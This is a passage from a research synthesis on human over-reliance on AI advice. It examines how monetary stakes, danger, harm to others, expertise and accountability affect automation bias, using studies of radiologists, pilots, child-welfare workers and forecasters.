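Experiments that raised the stakes don't give much support to the view that over-reliance would disappear if mistakes mattered, because people would check the advice. Nor do they give much support to the opposite view, that a problem found with nothing at stake must be worse in war or surgery. Both views start from the difference in stakes between the laboratory and the field. A volunteer who misjudges a hotel review loses a bonus at worst, while a child may go without treatment if a clinical officer in Nairobi overlooks a heart defect.

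"Stakes" can mean what the participant may win or lose, danger to the participant, or harm to someone else. Researchers have often varied payments, though seldom by much, and have varied danger by simulating it. In experiments with agents, harm to others has mostly been fictional. Holbrook's drone operators saw photographs of children, and the patients in Qazi's trial existed only on paper. Yet harm to others is usually the main stake for a radiologist or an officer at a headquarters, who are in little physical danger themselves.

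### A month's income for a right answer

One of the most demanding tests of whether higher pay makes people more careful did not involve an agent. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. A right answer could earn the usual laboratory bonus of about $1.30 in some sessions, chosen at random, and $130 in the rest, which was more than the median participant's monthly income. The laboratory has a strict rule against deceiving participants, and two-thirds of them later recalled the exact bonus.

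One question required the calculation that a clinic needs to interpret a positive mammogram. Among women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure because they neglect the 1% base rate. The students also did a card puzzle about testing a rule and answered trick questions. In one of these, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the students had to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 shillings, though 10 is tempting.

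| Task | Extra time with the large bonus | Right answers with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 35% | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, as percentages | 47% | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 52% | 25% | +7.5 |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 |
| Card puzzle, about the drinking age | 28% | 59% | +2.8 |

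Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. They took 24% longer with the large bonus, but the number influenced their estimates just as much. The large bonus increased effort on every task but had little effect on accuracy. Economists and students asked to predict the results expected performance to improve by about 25%.

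Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a tempting answer but does not teach them how to solve a problem. Anyone who checks the answer of 10 shillings will find that the bat and ball would cost 120 together. A student who doesn't know how to combine a base rate with a test result can't check an answer this way. With the large bonus, students spent almost seven and a half minutes on each base-rate question given in percentages, and about nine in ten still got it wrong.

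The results don't rule out moderate gains from higher stakes on the easier versions. The improvement could be as large as 18 points for base rates with a diagram, but no more than 4 for the version in percentages.

The same distinction applies to checking an agent's advice. Higher stakes may help when an officer can verify a flagged building by opening a current map, because that mainly takes effort. But working out how likely a flagged person is to be a fighter, when few people in the area are, requires knowing how to do the calculation, which higher stakes won't supply.

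### How payment can distort reliance

Experiments with agents usually involve much smaller sums. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed literature up to November 2023 and found 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. One study paid $1 for finishing and $5 more for accuracy above 65%. Another added five cents for a right answer and deducted two cents for a wrong one.

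Thirty-six of the papers described using payment for a purpose such as simulating stakes or making the experiment more realistic, but only 12 discussed its effect. Among the few that varied payment, one found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect lay people's trust in a model. Kaur and colleagues note that these studies used different tasks and measured different things, so their results can't establish whether higher payment generally improves reliance.

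Paying people for accuracy can even encourage over-reliance. Kaur and colleagues discuss a trip-planning experiment that paid £0.20 for each right answer. Suppose the participant from our earlier example, who judged 40 scans with an agent that was right on 30, were paid at the same rate. They would earn £5.20 working alone and £5.60 using the advice as they did. If they followed the agent every time, they would earn £6 and could finish much sooner. A participant who wanted the money would have good reason to do this, even though it would score 100% on over-reliance.

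One alternative is to pay extra for right answers when the agent is wrong. But if each scan has only two possible answers, someone who rejects all the advice will be right on the ten scans where the agent is wrong. If those answers earn more than £0.60 each, rejecting everything pays better than following everything. Kaur and colleagues considered rewarding appropriate reliance in this way in the trip-planning study, but decided against it because it would encourage the behaviour they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the other option, paying for overall accuracy, leaves room for over-reliance.

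A bonus can also set the wrong threshold for calling a scan positive. If a right answer earns five cents and a wrong one loses two, either kind of error leaves the participant seven cents worse off, so they should call a scan positive only when the probability of cancer is above 0.50. Flagged patients in our screening programme had a probability of 0.155. The programme should recall them, but a participant maximising the bonus should call every flagged scan healthy. Researchers could correct this by making a miss reduce the bonus by twenty times as much as a false alarm, to match the programme's weighting of the two errors, but the participant would still be responding to money rather than to a patient's illness.

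### Danger to the participant

To make mistakes feel dangerous without putting volunteers in serious danger, researchers at Humboldt University in Berlin built a virtual world in which participants walked along a ramp to repair a machine. Before stepping out, participants had to diagnose the atmosphere outside from instrument readings and choose a protective coating. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who did not get back quickly enough fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some rounds and 70 metres in others.

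An automated aid gave 34 participants an exact diagnosis and named the coating to mix. For the other 31, it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to consult the instruments to finish the task. The researchers told participants that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify it, then measured how many of the necessary readings each person checked.

People who received a full diagnosis checked less than those who received a partial one, but they checked more at 70 metres than at half a metre. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre to 0.69 at 70 metres. People with the full diagnosis also took about 10% longer over each repair at 70 metres. The danger of a fall therefore reduced unchecked reliance but did not eliminate it. Trust ratings were about the same at both heights, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have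 shown the change in behaviour.

It is less clear whether the extra checking made people safer. The aid was never wrong, so checking it could not have caught an error, and the share of correct diagnoses did not differ significantly between the heights. The researchers also excluded as outliers three people who never checked the aid. These people relied on it most, so excluding them may have made unchecked reliance look rarer than it was.

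The sense of danger also faded during the session, especially at 70 metres. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* describes a similar effect in people who walked along a virtual plank in mid-air. The experiment confirmed that participants felt at greater risk the further out they went, and the paper's title links growing risk-taking to a weakening emotional response. A radiologist who reads scans every day may likewise stop feeling what is at stake in each one, even though the stakes are just as high.

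Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) found larger changes in a driving simulator. Forty people travelled along a motorway in a car that steered itself, leaving them free to watch videos. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, heavy rain reduced visibility, the car swerved slightly four times, and the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

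| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

But this experiment changed more than the stakes. Risk depends on both how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The swerves and the rain gave drivers reason to think that the automation was more likely to fail, which would justify watching it more closely even if a crash would be no more severe. The Berlin experiment is a cleaner test of severity because the greater height made a fall worse without making the aid less reliable. Everyone in the driving study also completed the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would, if anything, have hidden the effect, since people usually come to trust automation more as they use it.

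Earlier studies summarised by Ebinger and colleagues had inconsistent results. In one decision task, people relied less on automated suggestions when mistakes had worse consequences. In a driving game, players took control more often in extreme situations. In another study, people relied no less on navigation suggestions when the situation became riskier.

### Harm to someone else

Participants responding to a story about a strike can choose to protect civilians without risking anything, whereas a commander who makes the same choice may lose the target or expose soldiers to attack. People may therefore show more restraint in a story than they would in a real strike. They could also show less, since an imaginary death may be less disturbing than a real one. We can't tell from answers to hypothetical questions which effect is stronger.

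Games with real money offer a limited comparison. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. When the sum is small, punishing an unfair offer costs little. Enke and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that when the sums are large, people behave more like the selfish players of economic theory, who would accept any offer above zero. Large stakes also often change behaviour in other tasks that depend on what people want, though they did little to correct the students' reasoning errors.

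An officer deciding whether to follow an agent has to estimate the probability that its flag is right and decide how much certainty a strike requires. Higher stakes may change how much certainty the officer requires without improving the estimate. This would fit the Israeli experiment, in which officers' aversion to the system was especially strong when they expected high collateral damage. However, the money games are only a rough guide. A larger sum raises what both players can lose, so the games can't separate concern for the other person from concern for oneself.

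To measure the effect of harm to others directly, researchers would have to decide at random which mistakes injured a real person. This would be unethical, and a bystander could not meaningfully consent to it.

Medical trials with real patients do not show whether clinicians use an agent differently because patients are at risk. The Swedish and Kenyan trials randomly assigned who received care with an agent, but a missed illness was just as serious in either group, so the trials can only show whether an agent helps when patients are at risk. Researchers also can't give clinicians dangerous advice about real patients to see who follows it, which is why Qazi's team put the dangerous advice in written cases instead.

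Some indirect evidence comes from comparing the same people at work and in the laboratory. Gur's nine radiologists performed better in the clinic, as one would expect if they took more care over real patients. But in another study, radiologists who came across test scans in their normal workload missed more cancers than they did in a separate laboratory session, although they presumably believed that patients were waiting for the results. In both studies, the share of scans with cancer also differed between the two settings, so neither study can isolate the effect of having a real patient.

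Hospitals could also use their records to compare how clinicians respond to an agent's advice on minor and serious decisions. A doctor might reject the advice more often when the recommended drug can kill. But serious cases also tend to get more time, more tests and more senior staff, and the doctor may fear blame as well as harm to the patient. The comparison can therefore show whether reliance differs, but not how much of the difference is due to the possible harm to the patient.

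### Would real stakes remove over-reliance?

Raising the stakes is not by itself a reason to reject advice. If a false alarm and a miss both become a hundred times worse, the ratio between them stays the same, and so does the threshold for acting. A participant in Holbrook's experiment who thought the robot was more likely to be right should still defer to it, however many lives depend on the answer.

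Higher stakes do make checking more valuable. Suppose a ten-minute check would raise the chance of a correct decision from 90% to 95%. The check is worth five cents on average if a mistake costs $1, but if a mistake kills someone, it prevents an average of one death in every twenty decisions, and few people would think ten minutes too long for that. Participants in the Berlin experiment checked more at 70 metres, which is consistent with this reasoning.

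Checking helps only if the person has something to examine, knows how to interpret it and has enough time. Holbrook's participants could not look at the photograph again. A soldier with 20 seconds per target may care a lot about getting it right and still have no chance to consult another source. The students in Nairobi had time and a strong incentive, but most could not solve the base-rate problem.

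Evidence from clinics also suggests that real consequences are not enough to make people careful. The American radiologists who read real patients' mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection had lower sensitivity with it. They may have used it on harder cases, but the result gives no sign that the risk to patients stopped them from overlooking cancers the software missed.

### Must the problem be worse in war or surgery?

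Both the Berlin participants and the Israeli personnel relied less on the system when more was at stake. A laboratory study with nothing at stake could therefore overestimate how often people accept advice without checking it. But if a real emergency also leaves people less time to check, the study could underestimate how often they accept it unchecked.

People who expect over-reliance to be worse in the field may also be thinking of how much harm each error does rather than how often errors occur. Suppose volunteers follow six out of ten wrong recommendations and officers follow three. The officers rely on bad advice half as often, but the consequences are worse because their mistakes may kill people, while the volunteers' mistakes cost them a few pence.

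Relying less on an agent is not always the careful choice. Ebinger's drivers took over more than twice as often in the rain, which is an improvement only if they could handle the rain better than the automation. If a clinician becomes wary of a cancer-detection system because a patient's life is at risk, they may reject a correct flag and send the patient home. In our screening programme, a missed cancer is so serious that clinicians have reason to follow a flag even when it is probably false.

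In targeting, higher stakes can justify acting on less evidence. The officer who considered a wrongful strike ten times as bad as missing a real fighter needed a probability above 0.909 that the target was a fighter, so the agent's flag, at 0.90, was not enough. Suppose soldiers nearby are now in danger, making a missed fighter four times as bad as before. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 10:4 and the threshold drops to 0.714, so by this calculation the officer can now strike on the same flag.

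## Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Doctors and officers have knowledge that laboratory volunteers lack, so they may be better at noticing when an agent is wrong. The evidence suggests they are, but expertise is far from complete protection. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in fewer than half the cases where an agent suggested a wrong one. When a fault corrupted their software's risk scores, child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania did better than the radiologists because they had other sources of information. Some experts also reject good advice, so researchers who count only how often people follow bad advice can overestimate how much expertise protects them.

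### How expertise could help

An expert is usually right more often than a beginner before seeing any advice, and this alone changes how they should respond to it. We saw earlier that someone with a 60% chance of being right should defer when an agent that is right 80% of the time disagrees. But an expert who is right 90% of the time should keep their own answer, even without knowing why the agent disagrees. The probability that the expert is right and the agent wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

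Experts may also have information that the agent lacks. A language model that reads a clinician's notes cannot take account of a heart murmur unless the clinician hears it and writes it down. Such information can justify overriding an agent that is more accurate on average, because it concerns this patient. In other cases the expert has no extra information but can check the agent's output, for instance by recognising that a marked spot on a scan is a harmless blood vessel. But years of practice may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

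| What the expert has | Response to right advice | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Better unaided judgement | Seldom needs it; may reject some that would have helped | Keeps a correct first answer more often |
| Information the agent lacks | Usually follows it | Rejects it when the information contradicts it |
| Ability to check the output | Follows it after checking | Rejects it if the error is visible |
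| Misplaced confidence | Rejects it | Rejects it, but not because it is wrong |

Skill and overconfidence both lead people to reject wrong advice. To tell the two apart, researchers also have to record how people respond to correct advice.

### Radiologists and wrong ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, though no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group. We calculated the last row of the table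 from the two rows above it.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 11 years |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Correct over all 40 | 62% | 64% | 71% |

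Experience helped protect radiologists against wrong advice, and probably not just by making them less willing to take any advice. The very experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong and about equally well when it was right. If they had simply ignored the system, they would have lost the benefit of its right answers. However, they may have needed that benefit less, so they could have been somewhat reluctant to take advice and still done as well as the others.

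Someone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 mammograms correctly. The two less experienced groups did worse because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones. The very experienced group did only slightly better than 70%.

The inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two. People who believe this, like Holbrook's drone operators, have good reason to defer. The inexperienced radiologists were also more easily drawn towards ratings that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced. In screening, ratings that are too high lead to needless recalls, which our earlier programme treated as much less serious than missed cancers.

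The radiologists never rated the scans without suggestions, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. As in Qazi's trial, the gap in performance between right and wrong suggestions therefore does not show how much harm the wrong ones did.

Sánchez points out that the system's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The high rate raises the number of mistakes in a session, but not necessarily the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion once a month may be less watchful than those who see 12 in an afternoon. The advantage of the very experienced group was also measured in only five people.

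*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a later experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans both with and without an agent's marks. On scans where the agent raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone but 23% when they saw the mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

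All three groups performed about equally well on those scans without help, so better unaided judgement is unlikely to explain the difference. The very experienced readers may have been better at checking the marks, or they may have paid less attention to marks in general. Their response to false alarms is consistent with both explanations. Each percentage also comes from only 30 readings.

Experience seems to offer less protection when an agent fails to mark something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. Being able to find most of these cancers unaided does not protect readers if they stop using their own judgement when they have AI. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation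 Bias*, the set included 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms, so the AI was wrong on nearly half the cases, and the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) tried to distinguish checking from deferring by asking radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, why they had changed their minds after seeing an AI's output. When residents changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly among seeing something they had overlooked until the AI pointed to it, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Residents use their training when they look again at a spot the AI has marked, but not when they merely feel reassured by its output, so that reassurance is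 only as reliable as the AI.

### Experts who turn down good advice

Radiologists in these experiments relied too much on the agent, whereas national security professionals in another study relied too little on an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave 70 of these professionals and 301 lay people the same four questions. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then estimated again. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm.

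| Question | Advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the person in this photograph weigh? | 163 lb | 164 lb |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% likely | No, it sold 76,230 |
| Will a North American or EU country impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016? | 12% likely | Yes, on 29 December |
| Will Britain formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% likely | Yes, on 29 March |

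The researchers measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice. Someone who first says 40%, receives advice of 20% and settles on 35% has moved a quarter of the way. Research on forecasting suggests that people should move halfway towards the advice of someone about as good as they are, but they typically move only about 30%. The professionals moved less than that, whether the advice came from people or from an algorithm. Lay people moved further, especially when the advice came from an algorithm.

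Taking little advice made the professionals less accurate. On the three forecasts, professionals and lay people did about equally well with advice from people, but lay people did better than professionals when the advice came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues note that the professionals' limited use of advice fits an earlier finding that experienced lawyers gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did.

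Three forecasts are too few to judge accuracy reliably, though. The advice about cyber sanctions was badly wrong, but it would have been nearly perfect if the sanctions had come four days later. The groups also differed in more than expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, and they competed for an iPad while the lay people competed for $10. The professionals' lower reliance on advice is an average over all four tasks, including guessing a stranger's weight, which national security work doesn't obviously prepare people to do. The professionals may therefore have been reluctant to take advice in general, rather than confident in their knowledge of world affairs.

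How people respond to advice may depend as much on the type of question as on who they are. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists and someone could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasts, which nobody can check at the time. The radiologists who accepted wrong ratings and the security professionals who discounted good forecasts fit this division. These two experiments don't show whether radiologists would discount forecasts just as readily.

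Physicians may reject good advice too. In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, physicians with access to the model scored far below the model working alone. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or had prompted the model poorly, but they tested neither explanation. In another study, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert, according to Sánchez. The security professionals also discounted good advice from both sources. How experts take advice in general may therefore matter more than how they feel about machines.

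### Pilots and students

In the 1990s, researchers working with NASA tested students and airline pilots on similar problems. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and said what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

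On average, students with the aid followed 3.9 of its six false instructions. They also missed 2.4 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.2 of the same six. Overall, though, the aided students handled 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the unaided group. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

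Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) tested pilots of modern airliners in flight scenarios with similar opportunities for error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

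This does not mean that pilots are more gullible than students. The students' figure is an average over six minor events, and the instruments that contradicted the aid were on the screen in front of them. The pilots faced a single, frightening event. An airliner can usually fly with one engine shut down, while an uncontrolled fire may destroy it, so under the threshold rule, a pilot could justify shutting down the engine even if the fire message was probably false. But in a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

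So the pilots knew the right procedure but did not follow it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that they expected to see but that had not been there. Experience may have contributed, because someone who knows what usually accompanies a fire can fill in the missing signs. Such false memories also make an expert's account of a decision less reliable as evidence. An officer who sincerely recalls checking a second source before a strike may be mistaken, so investigators would need a record of which sources the officer opened.

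Teaching people how automated aids fail may help, even though knowledge of flying did not. In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka found that those who had learned about these errors followed an average of 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The training did not change how many events they missed. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor giving them a partner made a significant difference. In a parallel study, the bias persisted among pairs of pilots.

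### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied wrong advice in real service, where introducing it on purpose would have been unethical. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that combines hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval.

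For some time, a fault replaced some of the records in the calculation with zeros. The researchers later worked out what the software should have shown and compared that with what the workers did.

| What the screen showed | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory", but should not have been | 57% |

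The workers investigated cases with a falsely low displayed score about twice as often as other cases with the same displayed score. They seem to have chosen well, because after the investigation, social workers accepted more than half of these families for services, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated in the same score range.

The workers had heard the call, which the software did not use, and they could look up the family's records, which were still correct in the county's system. A worker who read about a long history of neglect had a reason to investigate whatever score the screen showed, even without noticing the fault. Because the fault did not affect the worker's own evidence, the worker provided the independent check that our officer needed from a colleague. The workers had also learned to interpret the records before the software existed, and De-Arteaga and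 colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

Expertise protected less well against scores that were too high. The workers investigated 57% of cases that the software had wrongly labelled mandatory, only nine percentage points below the figure for all mandatory cases. They needed a supervisor's approval to close these cases, which may have discouraged them from doing so. They may also have considered a needless investigation less harmful than leaving a child in danger, although investigations can distress families.

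The comparison is not an experiment, and cases with falsely low scores differed from the others in more than the score, because replacing records with zeros mostly affects families that have records. "Wrong" also means different from what the software should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. Still, the study is good evidence that professionals in real service need not follow a score blindly, and it identifies a condition that helps them. Even an experienced officer lacks that condition if they receive only a summary drawn from the same database as the agent's recommendation.

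### When the agent is better than the expert

Experts have less reason to override agents as the agents improve. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 75% of cases and a language model 92%, and their errors are independent. The doctor alone is then right in 6% of cases and the model alone in 23%. When only one of them is right, it is nearly four times as likely to be the model, so a doctor who knows nothing more about the case should defer to it.

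Selective overriding could still help, but only slightly. If the doctor overrides the model in half of the 6% of cases where only the doctor is right, and in a tenth of the 23% where only the model is right, accuracy rises from the model's 92% to 92.7%. If the doctor wrongly overrides the model in a fifth of that 23% instead, accuracy falls to 90.4%, which is worse than always following the model.

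To override the model well, a doctor must be able to recognise its mistakes. Sánchez suggests that this is easier with a mark on a scan than with a diagnosis written by a language model. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who could not have reached the diagnosis alone may not be able to tell whether the model's argument for it is sound. A fluent explanation may make the doctor more confident without helping them judge whether the diagnosis is right. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that would explain the GPT-4 result, but the trial did not test it.

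Doctors who cannot judge the model's reasoning may still be able to test its conclusion. If a diagnosis implies that the patient's potassium should be low, a blood test can check this. An examination may also reveal something the model hasn't been told. In our example, a new finding must favour the doctor's diagnosis over the model's by a factor of about four to make the two equally likely. Test results are often that informative, but a vague sense that something is wrong may not be.

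Some failures can't be detected from any single case. The sepsis model mentioned earlier was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez argues that clinicians could not have noticed, because they see alerts one patient at a time. Another program used patients' predicted costs as a measure of how ill they were, and selected patients for extra care on that basis. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, the program selected too few Black patients. A doctor could have agreed with every cost prediction without discovering this problem, which took an audit of nearly 50,000 patients to find.

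When an agent outperforms its users, whoever can see its record over many cases has part of the expertise needed to supervise it. A hospital that knows how often the agent is wrong, and for which patients, can tell its doctors when to check the agent's advice more closely. The treating doctor is still the expert on what the agent has not seen and on what the patient wants.

### When lay people can stand in for experts

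Radiologists and officers are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often test lay people instead. This is reasonable when professional knowledge would give no advantage. Holbrook's participants had to remember which symbol they had seen, and military training does not obviously help with that. Lay people may also be suitable for testing the screen, such as whether people can read a warning in the time available.

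For other questions, researchers can choose a task that lay people are good at. In the experiment with hotel reviews and bird photographs, participants judging birds were roughly like specialists working with a weaker agent, while similar participants judging reviews were like beginners working with a better one. Researchers can also train volunteers until they reach a set level of accuracy. Such training would have made the comparison between cadets and the public more informative, since many of the public could barely identify the aircraft.

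Matching accuracy in this way does not give volunteers the other information that professionals have. A volunteer who saw only the Allegheny scores could not listen to the call or read the records, and would probably follow wrong scores more often than the hotline workers did. Researchers could give volunteers a simplified file, but volunteers would also have to learn to interpret it.

Even a suitable lay sample is better for detecting a problem than for estimating its size. Students and pilots both acted on false prompts, so the students' mistakes were a useful warning to airlines. But the students' error rate of 65% would have been a poor forecast of how many pilots would shut down an engine.

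Results from lay people can also be a poor guide to how professionals will behave. Lay participants tested by Logg and colleagues gave more weight to a forecast if it came from an algorithm, while professionals gave forecasts little weight whatever their source. An intelligence agency that looked only at the lay results might expect its analysts to make more use of algorithmic forecasts. Testing only 70 professionals on the same questions was enough to reveal the difference.

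## How does accountability change reliance?

A radiologist may have to explain a missed cancer in court, and an officer may have to explain a strike to an investigator, but laboratory volunteers rarely have to explain their decisions. In some experiments, students who expected to justify their decisions checked an automated aid more carefully, but airline pilots under similar demands did not perform significantly better than pilots without them. Studies with mock jurors suggest that fear of blame could lead doctors to follow an agent even when they have good reason to overrule it.

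### What people answer for, and when they find out

Accountability means expecting to have to justify a decision to someone else. Legal liability means a court can punish someone or order them to pay compensation. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. A radiologist who carelessly misses a cancer may be morally responsible but never called to account if nobody reviews the scan. A hospital may be liable for that radiologist's negligence even if its directors did nothing wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a further idea, the *sense* of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others.

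People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In our earlier example, the probability that a flagged person was a fighter was 0.978. An officer who always strikes at that probability will kill about 22 civilians in every 1,000 strikes, even if every decision was sound. An investigator who considers only outcomes would blame the officer for all 22 deaths, while one who considers the process would ask what the officer checked. Outcome accountability can also be too lenient, because an officer who strikes on a guess and happens to hit a fighter would not have to explain the decision.

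Many outcomes are better evidence of judgement than a few. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a forecasting tournament in which more than 1,000 people made predictions over ten months. Researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for reasoning shared their knowledge more effectively. A hospital that tracks thousands of scans could hold radiologists accountable for accuracy in a similar way. An investigator has much less evidence of a commander's judgement when the commander approves a few strikes and seldom learns who died.

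The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn that they will have to explain themselves. If they know beforehand, they can look for weaknesses in their reasoning while there is still time to change their minds, but if they find out afterwards they can only defend what they did. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. The benefits were clearest when people knew before deciding that they would be accountable, and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. If they do know, the easiest course is to say it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that for accountability to help, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend anything they have already said.

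A common safeguard is to have doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the agent's advice, which helps keep the two opinions independent. But if that first diagnosis enters the patient's record under the doctor's name, changing it may feel like admitting a mistake, and the doctor may defend it against good advice. A hospital could avoid this by treating the first diagnosis as a draft.

### Students who expected an interview

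Skitka, Mosier and Burdick applied these ideas to automation in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students flew a simulator like the one described earlier, again with a fallible automated aid. The researchers told some students that they would have to justify their strategies and results (Cummings, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, 2006).

The benefit of accountability depended on what students had to answer for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not accountable. Skitka reported that in the companion experiment with 80 students, where nobody had to justify anything, all but one of the students with the aid followed at least one false instruction, and 23% followed all six.

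Accountability had a good chance of working here because the correct information was on the same screen, which made checking easy for students. Like the large bonus in Nairobi, expecting an interview may make people try harder, but it cannot give an officer a missing map.

A later experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not held accountable.

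Professionals have responded less consistently. Mosier and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable, which had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had also stressed perceived accountability in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

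Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, so a promised interview may add little. In a study that involved no agent, auditors and salespeople both distorted information to favour whichever option was ahead. Accountability reduced this only among the salespeople, and only to a limited extent (INFORMS, *ACCOUNTABILITY KEEPS DECISIONS MORE HONEST –SOMETIMES– SAYS STUDY OF TWO PROFESSIONS*, 2000). Auditors may not have responded because their job already requires them to justify their work. If so, the student experiments measure the effect of introducing accountability where there was none, whereas a hospital or an army needs to know what happens when it adds more.

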